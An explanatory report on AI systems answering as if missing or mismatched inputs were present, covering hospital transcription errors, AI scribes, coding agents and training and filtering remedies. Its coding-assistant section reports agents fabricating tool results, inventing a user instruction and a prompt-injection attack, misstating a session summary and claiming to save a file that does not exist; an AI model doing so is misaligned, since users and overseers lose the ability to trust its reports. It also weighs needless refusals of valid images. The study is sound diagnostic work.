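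*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) concerns a smaller mismatch, in which a question includes a word such as "standing" that matches nothing in the image. The model may then answer as though the image showed what the word describes. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that measures of attention to the image were useful for diagnosis but unreliable as detectors on their own. Their main detector instead uses a separate image encoder.

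Training a probe to recognise a completely missing image would probably be easy, because a context with an X-ray can contain thousands of image tokens and a context without one contains none. However, the probe's success would not explain why a model describes the missing X-ray.

A better experiment would use only requests without images and compare those the model declines with those it answers. If the activations differed, researchers could alter those activations and see whether the model started asking for the image. They would also need to make the same change on requests with valid images, in case it just made the model decline more often.

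Even if a probe worked, only people who can read the model's activations could use it. Developers and anyone running an open model can do this, but a hospital that uses a commercial model through a programming interface would depend on the provider to run the probe and pass on its warning.

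## Reports from systems in use

Evidence from ordinary use comes from journalists, auditors, users and release notes listing the faults developers have fixed. In experiments, researchers remove or damage the input on purpose, but these sources rarely record exactly what the model received. It can therefore be hard to tell whether software lost the input before it reached the model or the model received it and ignored it.

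### Transcription in hospitals

Burke and Schellmann (2024) investigated the transcription tool Whisper and its use in hospitals for the Associated Press. For *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, published in October 2024, they interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers, three of whom gave figures for how often Whisper invented text. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, before he tried to improve the model. An engineer found it in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and a developer found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts.

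These counts depend on the length of the recordings. If errors occurred independently at the rate that Koenecke and colleagues found for single sentences, almost every hour-long meeting would contain at least one. Finding errors in eight in ten meetings therefore doesn't show that Whisper did worse on public meetings than in their audit. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason criticised the investigation for mixing anecdotes with studies and combining results from different versions of Whisper, software and kinds of audio.

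Whisper presumably received most of these recordings in full. Developers told the AP that Whisper tends to invent text during pauses, background sounds or music, when there is no speech to transcribe. Burke and Schellmann don't describe the audio behind the three counts, so it is unknown how much of the invented text occurred at such moments.

OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Even so, over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, which estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. The tool erased the original audio for "data safety reasons", according to Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that errors can't be caught without the original audio.

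Burke and Schellmann documented no invented sentence in a Nabla note. Their medical example, a nonexistent drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics", seems to come from the research recordings that Koenecke and colleagues used. Medical visits are confidential, and without the audio nobody could count the errors in those 7 million transcripts.

### The companies' replies

OpenAI told the AP that it continually studies how to reduce hallucinations and uses feedback when it updates its models. Raison and Humeau write in *How Nabla uses Whisper* that Nabla spent three years and $5 million training its own Whisper-based model on 7,000 hours of annotated medical conversations. Software extracts a note from the transcript, splits the note into single facts, and has a language model check each fact against the transcript and other information about the patient. The clinician then reviews the note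 before it goes into the patient's record.

The fact check can catch errors the software makes when summarising the transcript, but it is much weaker against errors in the transcript itself. If the speech recogniser adds "I take antibiotics" when nobody said it, a note that repeats this matches the transcript and passes the check, unless it conflicts with other information the software has about the patient. The main protection against such an error is then the clinician's memory of the visit.

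Four days after the AP report, Nabla (2024) published a test of its model on the 187 recordings for which Whisper had invented text in the Koenecke study. Its reviewers found no hallucinations in three passes. This is weak evidence, because Koenecke and colleagues had selected those recordings because an early 2023 version of Whisper had failed on them, and both a later version and other companies' systems had already done well on them. The recordings were also short interview segments, and complete medical visits, with their pauses and background noise, would be a better test. Still, Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a briefing for the health sector, cautioned that Whisper's faults do not prove that Nabla's adapted version shares them.

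Nabla kept its policy of not storing full recordings by default, citing ethics and privacy. Raison and Humeau said clinicians could store the audio of a particular visit if their employer allowed it and the patient consented. Nabla now advertises data retention policies that each organisation can configure, so whether anyone can check a note against the recording may depend on the customer's settings.

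OpenAI has since released other transcription models. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) reported that a new version of GPT-4o-mini-transcribe produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than "Whisper v2" in an internal test with background noise and silence. It gave no underlying rates, so the fall could have been from 40% to 4% or from 10% to 1%, a difference that would matter to a hospital. *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (OpenAI, 2026), a guide to moving to still newer models, advises customers to test how their software handles empty audio. It also advises customers who depend on Whisper's subtitle formats to keep using it, so the old model will remain in use for some time.

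### Later reports about medical scribes

About 5,000 doctors in Ontario, Canada, use AI scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the notes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined 20 scribes that the province had approved for doctors. Nine of them fabricated information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026). The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had occurred in procurement tests and not during real visits, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*.

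*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who did find such an error in her own medical letter. She had agreed to AI transcription and then read that she had used psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never taken. Unlike her, another doctor reading the letter could not immediately recognise the error.

The cause of the error is unclear in both cases. The speech recogniser may have added words during a pause, transcribed spoken words incorrectly, or produced a correct transcript that a second model summarised badly. Only the first would be an input hallucination. Determining which happened would require the recording, the transcript and the finished note.

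### Coding assistants that report output nobody produced

Coding assistants leave better records, because their software can log each command and its result. Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting Claude run commands and edit files, has a public tracker where users report faults. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) summarises several reports from soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026.

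Issue 63538 concerns commands that the model requests in parallel. If one fails, the software can cancel the others and return an empty result or a "Cancelled" notice for each. According to the report, the model invented plausible output for the cancelled commands, as well as an instruction from the user. In issue 63884, the model began describing results before the parallel tasks had finished. The output it described did not exist yet, or never would, so no real result had reached the model. A "Cancelled" notice would have made this clear to the model, but an empty result would not.

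yurukusa's account is second-hand and promotes a paid handbook about false claims of success. It also repeats users' observation that the problem disappeared or became rarer when they returned to Opus 4.7. That is hard to square with Anthropic's own tests, in which Opus 4.8 invented tool results less often than Opus 4.7. The tests may not have included cancelled parallel commands. Alternatively, users who switched models after a bad session may have credited the older model with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

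A programmer who had used Opus 4.8 for about two days, therealjhuber, gives a longer account in *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh∗t Up*. In the early hours of May 30, 2026, while reading a file, the model wrote that an attacker's hidden instructions had appeared in a tool's output, though not in the file itself. It retracted this two minutes later, after a search for such text found nothing. Twelve minutes after that, it reported another attack, this time in a different file, and asked the user how to proceed. He chose to investigate, then asked whether the attack was real, and the model admitted inventing it.

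He next asked for a summary of the session without any hallucinations. The summary reported that a command had returned a list of numbers from 404 to over 1000, although it had returned an empty list and that result was in the model's context. The files involved in the model's earlier claims were also readable. The user suspects that the very long session and standing instructions full of warnings about such attacks contributed, but he had no way to test this. His account also relies on quotations that Claude extracted from its own transcript, a questionable source given that it had already misreported the session.

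Sometimes the model doesn't send the request. In *Critical "Execution Hallucination" in Gemini API Shell-Tool Integration*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini 1.5 claimed to have called a tool when it had not. The user's log showed that the same connection had opened the calculator. If the report is right, no input was lost in transit, because the model never requested any. Gemini 1.5 is now several generations old.

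Anthropic has acknowledged at least part of the problem in Claude Code. According to its release notes for July 15, 2026, Claude now waits for background agents to finish before reporting on them "instead of fabricating results" (Anthropic, 2026). A week earlier, Anthropic changed notifications about background tasks to state that no human has replied, so that Claude does not act on approvals it has invented. The faults these changes address resemble those in issues 63884 and 63538, but Anthropic doesn't link the changes to either issue in the notes or estimate how often the faults occurred.

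### Unread files and inputs cut short

An agent can describe a file that it has failed to open. Wu Long, in *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code*, discusses a report about OpenClaw, another program that lets models run commands. A user asked for a script that would read a table and calculate basic statistics. The command failed because the software could not find Python, and the tool returned that error to the model. The model nevertheless replied with column names, row counts and statistics, and claimed to have saved the script, but no such file existed. The model never received the data, but it did receive the error message, so it could have answered honestly.

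Web links pose a similar risk. Anthropic's earlier instruction to Claude about URLs suggests that the company had seen the model act as if it could open them, though the instruction does not describe a particular incident.

In other cases, software loses part of the input without any notice to the model. Claude Code keeps an index of its notes from earlier sessions, and until July 2026 it silently cut the index short if it grew past a limit. Anthropic replaced the silent cut with an error message. Anthropic also fixed a bug that could lose a user's message sent while Claude was working, if Claude then reached its step limit. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists a fix for a search command that had been "silently skipping some text files". A model using this command could have concluded that a phrase was absent from a project when it was in a skipped file.

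Sub-agents, the extra copies of a model that work on parts of a task, could stop with an incomplete response if the computer went to sleep or the connection dropped, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (2026). Since September 2026 they have continued automatically.

These notes confirm that software faults have caused inputs to go missing in a widely used product. They do not show that Claude invented anything to fill the gaps. It may have given incomplete answers instead, which would be harder to notice than an imaginary attack.

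Even a fault that affects many users can take weeks to find. In spring 2026, a bug in Claude Code removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context at every turn. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Willison (2026), this made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive". The bug was one of three changes that led to many complaints. Anthropic began investigating in early March and fixed this bug on April 10. It said that it had struggled at first to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its staff's use nor its tests had initially reproduced the faults.

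### Why reports do not give a failure rate

A single well-documented report is enough to prove that a failure occurs in use, and it can show the harm that follows, such as a false drug history in a medical letter. Estimating how often it happens is much harder, because the number of reports depends on several unknown quantities:

reports = answers × share with invented input × share that users notice × share of those that they report.

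Raison and Humeau wrote that Nabla had processed 9 million visits in two years and that hallucination had "never been reported as a significant issue". Failure rates that differ by a factor of 100 can produce the same number of reports. Suppose that 1% of the notes contained an invention, clinicians noticed half of these, and they reported one in every 1,000 that they noticed. Nabla would have received 45 reports from 90,000 faulty notes. It would also have received 45 if only 0.01% of the notes were faulty and clinicians again noticed half but reported one in ten of those.

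Raison and Humeau acknowledge that users sometimes reported transcription errors. Some of these may have been invented words, which a clinician without the audio can't easily distinguish from misheard ones. Nabla's monitoring of clinicians' edits to their notes should be more informative than complaints because it doesn't depend on anyone filing a report, but the company gave no figures from it.

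Ontario officials similarly said that there were no reports of patient harm linked to the province's AI scribes, and that doctors must review the notes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. For such harm to be reported, someone would have to notice a false entry and connect it to a later injury. The absence of reports is therefore some evidence against frequent, obvious harm, but little evidence against errors that stay in a record unnoticed.

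The inventions that people notice are unlikely to be typical. A patient will probably object to psychedelic mushrooms in her record but may overlook a slightly wrong date for when her cough began. Reports therefore overrepresent strange inventions, and plausible ones may do more damage because they last longer. Counts of reactions on an issue tracker also reflect attention as well as frequency. The 15 reactions to issue 63538 could come from 15 affected users or from people who found the report interesting.

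A report is much more useful if someone can reproduce the failure. Armin Ronacher investigated a different fault in Opus 4.8, malformed tool calls, and could not reproduce it until another user gave him transcripts of the sessions in which it had occurred. When he continued that user's session, the model failed about 20% of the time. That rate applies only to a session that had already gone wrong, but it gave Ronacher a baseline for comparing remedies. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate, and a setting that enforces the correct format for tool calls eliminated the failures in his runs.

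## Training models to decline and filtering their inputs

A developer who wants a system to detect blank or wrong images can retrain the model to decline them, or filter its inputs and answers without changing the model. Both approaches prevent many mirages but also reject some valid images, which matters a great deal in ordinary use, where nearly all images are presumably valid.

### How TIDE works

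In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues published a training method called TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence) in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They argue that ordinary training may barely penalise a model for ignoring images and never covers invalid images. Each of TIDE's two stages addresses one of these problems.

Stage 1 teaches the model to match questions with images. Each training question comes with five candidates: the correct image, a wrong one from the same field, a wrong one from another field, and the correct images for two other questions. The software turns the question and each candidate into a list of numbers and computes their cosine similarity s, which is higher when the two lists are more alike. The loss is

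−log [exp(s₀ / 0.2) / Σ exp(sₖ / 0.2)], summed over all five candidates,

where s₀ is the score of the correct image. If the correct image scores 0.5 and the others 0.1, the loss is 0.43. If all five score the same, it is log 5 = 1.61, so a model that can't tell the images apart does badly however well it guesses answers. This stage changes only the projector, the component that passes the vision encoder's output to the language model.

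Stage 2 teaches the model when to decline. It uses 3,000 questions, each in four versions:

- with the correct image, where the target is the correct answer;
- with a black image, where the target is "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank";
- with a wrong image from the same field, where the target is a reply that the image does not show what the question asks about;
- with a wrong image from another field, where the target is the same reply.

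The question is worded identically in all four versions, so the model has to use the image to decide whether to decline. OpenAI applied a similar idea when it trained GPT-5 on requests with content removed. Ahmed and colleagues keep the language model's original weights fixed and train low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of added weights.

Ahmed and colleagues also prove that a contrast between right and wrong images rules out models that ignore the image. However, the proof applies to a contrast between probabilities of the correct answer, while Stage 1 uses similarity scores. When they trained a model on the version in the proof, mirages stayed near their original level, so the case for TIDE rests on its test results.

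### What TIDE achieved and what it cost

The researchers applied the same recipe to ten open models and repeated it on three of them with different random seeds, for 15 training runs in all. They tested each model on 1,000 new questions in the same four versions, including 3,000 invalid inputs. The mirage rate on the invalid inputs ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% after it. GPT-5.5 judged the replies, but human annotators found fewer mirages in a sample of them, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

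The rate of mirages that remained after training varied with the type of image. Ten of the 15 trained models produced none on black images, and the worst produced them on 1.1%. The rates ranged from 0.4% to 10.4% on wrong images from another field, and from 8.3% to 43.8% on wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray.

The four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differ only in their random seed, show what it takes to reduce these last mirages:

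| Version | Mirages: black image | Mirages: another field | Mirages: same field | False abstention | Correct with valid image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 23.7% | 37.5% | 2.6% | 47.0% |
| Run 1 | 1.1% | 6.7% | 35.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| Run 2 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 15.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| Run 3 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 15.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Run 4 | 0.3% | 5.1% | 30.9% | 7.1% | 51.7% |

Run 1 nearly eliminated mirages on black images and declined few valid images, but it was hardly better than the original model at detecting a wrong image from the same field. Runs 2 and 3 more than halved mirages on wrong images from the same field, but declined about a quarter of valid images. One run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest overall mirage rate, 2.9%, but it declined 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

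Developers can adjust this balance after training. Both refusals start with the same token, so adding a number b to that token's score at the first step multiplies its odds by eᵇ. On a separate set of 500 questions, Run 3 declined 29.2% of valid images and had a mirage rate of 6.0%. Setting b to −1.79, which divides the odds by six, lowered false abstention to 10.0% and raised the mirage rate to 10.3%. When the researchers adjusted Runs 1 and 3 to the same level of false abstention, the two runs' mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 percentage points. The random seed therefore mostly affected how readily the model declined, not how well it distinguished valid images from invalid ones.

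### Which training examples matter

To find out which examples were responsible, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different selections of them, without Stage 1:

| Training examples | Mirages: black image | Mirages: same field | Mirages: another field | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
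| Valid and black images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid images and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four versions | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

The model learned to decline black images without declining any valid ones. But adding only black images to the training data would make the model much worse at handling wrong images than the original was. Training on valid images encourages terse answers, and adding black images alone evidently doesn't stop the model from answering tersely when the image is wrong.

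Training the model to decline unanswerable questions about valid images did not help much either. As the last row shows, it still produced mirages on most invalid images. Wrong images drawn at random from the training set worked about as well as those selected by field.

The contribution of Stage 1 is doubtful. Used alone, it raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%. With the seed of Run 3, adding it to Stage 2 left the mirage rate at about 6% on the development questions, while false abstention rose from 22.2% to 29.2%. Adding it helped slightly on MMStar, a public benchmark not used in training. The mirage rate there was 38.0% for the original model, 7.3% after Stage 2 alone, and 5.2% after both stages, with no loss of accuracy. A developer with limited time could reasonably start with Stage 2.

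The training also carried over to new subjects. When the researchers left one of the ten fields out of Stage 2 and tested on that field, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, against 8.5% for models trained with both stages on all ten. An instruction to answer directly, which had doubled the original model's mirage rate, raised the trained model's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%. Although TIDE's training set contains no deliberately blurred images, a trained model also declined more often as valid images became blurrier. At the strongest blur, it declined 63.0% of them, against 27.4% for the original model. It answered 17.2% of all these images correctly, against 23.4% for the original model, so declining more often prevented many more wrong answers than correct ones.

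All these tests supplied an image, even if it was only a black one, so they don't show how a trained model responds when no image arrives.

### A detector that compares the image with the question

Customers who use a commercial model through a programming interface cannot retrain it. In June 2026, Miah and colleagues proposed a detector that works with any vision-language model. It sorts each request into three classes (related image, unrelated image, and blank or noise) and lets the answer through only if the image is related to the question.

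The detector first uses the pixels to measure how much brightness varies across the image, how unevenly detail is distributed, and whether the frequency spectrum is flat, as is typical of random noise. These measures identify blank images almost perfectly.

Judging whether a real picture fits the question is harder. For this the detector uses CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers so that a picture and a matching caption get similar lists. CLIP first estimates whether the image is medical or not, because the two kinds need different thresholds. It then processes the image in small patches through many layers. At each layer, the detector compares every patch with the question and averages the ten highest similarities. In a related image, some patches should match the question better and better in the later layers. The detector combines four measures into one score:

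score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late + 0.15 × (late − early) + 0.10 × slope.

"Early" and "late" are the averages over the first and second halves of the layers, and the slope is the trend across all of them. If someone asks about a fracture but the image shows a street scene, no patch should come to resemble the question, so the score stays low.

This part needs no training and can run before the vision-language model starts. The full version also has the vision-language model classify the image, and a small classifier trained on 4,000 examples combines all the signals. The full version has to wait for the model's reply, so it can only withhold a finished answer. The whole process takes about 6% longer than running the model alone.

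Tracking the layers adds little. In separating related from unrelated images, CLIP's final similarity alone had an AUROC of 0.824, against 0.814 for the combined score. With the same check for blank images run first, a single similarity measure from SigLIP, a newer model of the same type, reached 0.908, against 0.880 for the combined score. On ReXVQA's chest X-rays, the combined score did no better than chance at distinguishing the right X-ray from another one (0.497, where 0.5 is chance).

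Ahmed and colleagues compared TIDE with a filter that uses only SigLIP's similarity. In the 13 runs where they could set both to the same false abstention rate, TIDE produced clearly fewer mirages in nine, and the filter did in one. TIDE also tends to keep more correct answers. But the filter doesn't require retraining the model, so it may be more practical for someone who can't change the model.

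### Converting between mirage rates

Miah and colleagues report a mirage rate of 7.5% for the version without the trained classifier. This rate can't be compared directly with TIDE's rates, because Miah and colleagues divide by all requests, including valid ones, while Ahmed and colleagues divide only by the invalid ones.

Their test contains equal numbers of four kinds of request: the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, and a black image. Three quarters of the requests are therefore invalid. A system that answers everything lets through all of the invalid requests and none of the valid ones count against it, so its mirage rate is 75%. No system can score worse. To convert a rate into a share of the invalid requests, one divides it by 0.75, or multiplies it by 4/3:

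7.5% × 4/3 = 10%.

Without any protection, the 14 models in the test had mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%, or 76.4% to 100% when only invalid requests are counted. These figures are probably too high, since the judge looked only for signs of uncertainty and would count an accurate description of the wrong picture as a mirage. With the full detector, the rates were 5.9% to 7.2%, or 7.9% to 9.6% of invalid requests.

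The same results also set an upper limit on false abstention, the share of valid requests that are rejected. The version without the classifier put 83.5% of requests in the right class and accepted another 7.5% that were invalid. The remaining 9.0% were either valid requests that it rejected or invalid ones that it put in the wrong invalid class, such as a wrong image classed as blank. Valid requests made up 25% of the test, so it rejected at most 9.0 / 25 = 36% of them. The true figure may be close to that limit, because the researchers found that most errors were confusions between related and unrelated images.

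### Asking the model to check

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to check the image before it answers. Ahmed and colleagues found that instructing Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when necessary lowered its mirage rate to 7.0% but made it decline 38.0% of valid images. When they had it first decide whether the image supported the question, the mirage rate fell to 0.8%, but the model declined 71.4% of valid images.

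Stronger models do much better. Miah and colleagues had each model classify the image and answer the question in the same reply. The table shows their results, converted as described above and rounded. "Valid rejected" is an upper limit.

| Model | Prompt: invalid let through | Prompt: valid rejected | Full detector: invalid let through | Full detector: valid rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 3% | 8% | 22% |
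| GPT-5.4 | 24% | 2% | 9% | 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 16% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13% | 6% | 9% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 79% | 21% | 8% | 36% |

For Claude Opus 4.8, the prompt alone let through about 15% of invalid requests and rejected hardly any valid ones. The full detector let through roughly half as many invalid requests but may have rejected seven or eight times as many valid ones. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher (88.2% versus 87.8%), but only because three quarters of the test requests were invalid.

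The prompt does not help weak models. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision accepted most wrong images, and BLIP2-OPT-2.7B called every image related. Phi-3.5-Vision had a low mirage rate, but only because it called nearly every image unrelated.

### Giving the model a hint

*CLIP-UP* (Vardi, Nir and Shamir, 2025) combined the two approaches by passing a separate matcher's results to the vision-language model instead of using them to block requests. The matcher, a variant of CLIP, turns the image and the question into two lists of numbers and multiplies them entry by entry. The products tend to be larger when the image and the question fit together. For multiple-choice questions, it does this once for each option. A small trained layer then converts the results into one extra token-like input, which the vision-language model receives along with the image and the question.

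The basic version leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a stronger version adds low-rank adapters that use the same signal. Vardi and colleagues trained the multiple-choice versions on about 700 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. They measured dual accuracy on MM-UPD, averaged over its mismatched images and two kinds of faulty answer options.

InternVL3-8B scored 0% before training, but that figure is misleading because its prompt required the letter of an option, leaving it no way to decline. With a prompt that allowed it to decline, it scored 70.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 71.6%, and the stronger version of CLIP-UP raised it to 79.2%. The model's accuracy on valid questions fell from 89.0% to 85.8%.

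Much of the gain comes from learning to decline at all. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.1%, and the basic version of CLIP-UP raised that to 51.2%. When the researchers gave the model the same extra input for every question, so that the input contained nothing about the image, it still scored 45.3%. The matcher's evidence therefore accounts for only about six points of the gain.

The method also works less well on open-ended questions, where the basic version cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on valid questions from 68.4% to 39.7%. Vardi and colleagues do not expect it to help with general requests such as "What is in this image?", which fit any picture. In Miah and colleagues' comparison, CLIP-UP had an AUROC of 0.782 as a stand-alone detector, compared with 0.918 for their full detector.

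### Comparing answers with and without the image

Another approach is to test whether the image affects the answer. *MARCUS*, by O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, describes a system that interprets electrocardiograms, heart ultrasound and heart MRI. According to Asadi and colleagues, a coordinating program sends rephrased versions of each question to the specialist models and compares their answers with those they give without the image. If removing the image hardly changes the answers, the program treats them as probable mirages.

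Asadi and colleagues report that this lowered the system's mirage rate to zero and preserved its diagnostic accuracy, although its component models had mirage rates similar to those of leading general models. The result is impressive, but it covers one system in one specialty, and they do not mention how often the system withheld a good answer.

This method can cause false abstentions. If a patient's electrocardiogram is normal and the model would also have guessed "normal" without it, the two answers match even though the model read the recording correctly. The method can also miss invented answers, because two of them can differ by chance, as Gemini-3-Pro's diagnoses of missing images did. The rephrased questions presumably help, because they show how much the answers vary anyway. Each extra question requires another run of the model, so the method takes several times as much computation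 as answering once.

The comparison also doesn't protect against a mix-up of patients. Another patient's electrocardiogram would change the answer, and the program would correctly treat the change as a sign that the model had used the image.

### What false abstention costs in ordinary use

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests with images, and 1% of them are invalid. Nobody has published a reliable figure for this share, but 1% seems more realistic than the 75% in both tests. The four Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs had false abstention rates of 3.5% to 25.0%. At those rates, a model trained with TIDE would decline about 350 to 2,475 of the 9,900 valid requests while catching at most 100 invalid ones.

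The original model already declined some valid images and caught some invalid ones, so the fair comparison is with its results:

| Version | Mirages among 100 invalid requests | Valid requests declined out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 257 |
| Run 1 | 14 | 347 |
| Run 3 | 6 | 2,475 |

Run 1 prevents 31 mirages but adds 90 refusals, or about three for each mirage prevented. That trade-off would be good for a medical service and probably for most others. Run 3 prevents only eight or nine more mirages than Run 1 and declines over 2,100 more valid requests, about 250 for each additional mirage prevented. Those extra refusals are justified only if a mirage does about 250 times as much harm as a needless refusal.

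A refusal also means something different in practice than it did in the test. If π is the share of requests that are invalid, c the share of invalid requests that the model declines, and f the false abstention rate, then

P(invalid | declined) = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

For Run 3, c is at most 94.2% and f is 25.0%. About 92% of its refusals were justified in the test, where π was 75%, but fewer than 4% would be if π were 1%. Users who were repeatedly and wrongly told that their X-ray does not show what they asked about would soon stop believing the message, even when it was true. Sending the image again would not help, because the model would probably decline it again.

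The classification prompt and the full detector swap rank for the same reason. With Claude Opus 4.8, the prompt would let through 15 of the 100 invalid requests and reject at most about 280 valid ones. The detector would let through only 8 invalid requests but might reject as many as 2,200 valid ones.

The mix of faults in practice will also differ from the test's. Ahmed and colleagues used equal numbers of black images, wrong images from the same field and wrong images from another field. If most real faults are blank files, Run 1 would catch nearly all of them. In a radiology department, where a wrong image is usually another X-ray, Run 1 would miss about a third of them.

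### Which faults to leave to the model

The software that builds a request can tell for certain whether it contains an image, so the model shouldn't have to judge this. Nor does it need to judge whether an image is wholly black or white, since a simple measurement of the pixels can detect that. Training a model to decline such images is still a sensible second safeguard, because it appears to make the model decline almost no valid requests.

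The model is more useful for faults that can only be found by looking at the image. It can detect that a question about a fracture came with a photograph of a receipt, or that an X-ray is too blurred to read. Strong models can do much of this when asked, and training helps weaker ones. Developers should set the threshold for declining using a realistic mix of requests, in which most images are valid, rather than the balanced sets that researchers use to compare methods.

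Neither the model nor an image-matching filter can reliably catch a good X-ray of the wrong patient. Confirming whose X-ray it is requires information from outside the image, such as the patient's identity number in the hospital's records.

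## Checks in the surrounding software and how to test them

Much of the checking doesn't need a model. A few lines of ordinary code can compare two page counts or measure how dark an image is, and they give the same result every time.

### What ordinary code can check

| Fault | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The message mentions a file, but the request has none | Look for words such as "attached" and count the files | A failed upload in a conversation that already has an older image |
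| The file is damaged | Decode the whole file | A file that opens but shows the wrong thing |
| The image is blank | Measure how much the brightness varies | A black image with a white label |
| Pages or rows are missing | Compare the number in the file with the number sent | Pages that have lost their pictures |
| The file changed on the way | Compare checksums | Any fault after the comparison |
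| The text lost its end | Compare the token count with the expected count | Small losses |
| A tool failed | Read its error flag and check the format of its result | A plausible wrong value |

Gmail and Outlook already warn people who write "attached" and attach nothing, and a chat program could do the same. It should ask whether the user forgot a file rather than block the message, because some messages containing the word, such as "How is a tendon attached to bone?", need no file. If the conversation already contains an X-ray, the program could show which image the model will use, so that a user who meant to attach a new one notices if it is missing.

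A program has to decode the entire file to find damage. An image's dimensions are stored near the start of the file, so a program that reads only those will accept a file whose second half is missing. Some decoders also have a setting that allows incomplete files, which the developer needs to turn off.

A completely uniform image is easy to detect because its brightness has a standard deviation of zero. But X-rays often carry a white letter that marks the left or right side. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the letter covers 1% of an otherwise black image, the standard deviation is 255 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 25, which could pass for a real picture. Dividing the image into small squares and counting the uniform ones is safer. Good X-rays have black margins too, so the developer should use real images to decide how many uniform squares to allow. Voice activity detection can be used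 to catch silent recordings.

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file. If the file changes, the checksum almost certainly changes too. Checksums can also help confirm that a file is relevant. For example, if a hospital's archive stores each X-ray's checksum with the patient's record number, code can confirm that the file belongs to the patient whose record is open. The code must compare the checksums before the X-ray is converted to another format, because conversion changes the bytes.

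Code can also check a file against the provider's limits. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's main interface for programmers reads at most the first 1,000 rows of each spreadsheet sheet and adds a summary written by a model. If a sales sheet has 1,500 rows, the model can't add up the last 500 from what it receives. A program that counts the rows first can send longer sheets to a tool that opens the whole file, which OpenAI recommends for totals and other calculations. The interface also drops pictures from Word files and other non-PDF documents, as ChatGPT Enterprise does. A program can check a Word file for pictures and convert it to PDF if it has any.

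### Why "upload complete" is not enough

The message "upload complete" usually means that a server has stored the file. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why a confirmation from the middle of a process is weak evidence about its outcome.

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is a program that copies a file from computer A's disk to computer B's disk. Computer A reads the file and sends it over the network in small packets. Computer B reassembles the data and writes it to its own disk. The disk may return wrong data, a program may make a mistake while copying, memory may briefly fail, the network may lose a packet, or either computer may crash. A perfect network would remove only one of these five threats.

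Saltzer and his co-authors therefore recommend a check at the two ends. After writing the file, computer B reads it back from its disk, calculates a checksum and sends this to computer A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the checksums differ, the program starts again. The check covers every step in between and can detect faults that nobody anticipated.

Programmers at M.I.T. assumed that their network was reliable because it used a checksum on each hop between gateways, the computers that joined its parts. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. The swaps happened inside the gateway, where no checksum protected the data. They corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printouts.

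Saltzer and colleagues make a similar point about delivery confirmations. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned a notice whenever it delivered a message to a computer. The notice was of little use to applications because it did not show whether the computer had acted on the message.

"Upload complete" is a notice of the same kind. After a server stores an X-ray, software still has to take it through several steps to the model's context, and an error in any of them can leave the model without the image.

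A checksum doesn't work for these last steps because the context contains tokens, not the file's bytes, so there is nothing to compare with the original checksum. A developer can use checksums until the provider decodes the file, but after that needs other evidence, such as a token count or a detail that the model reads back from the file.

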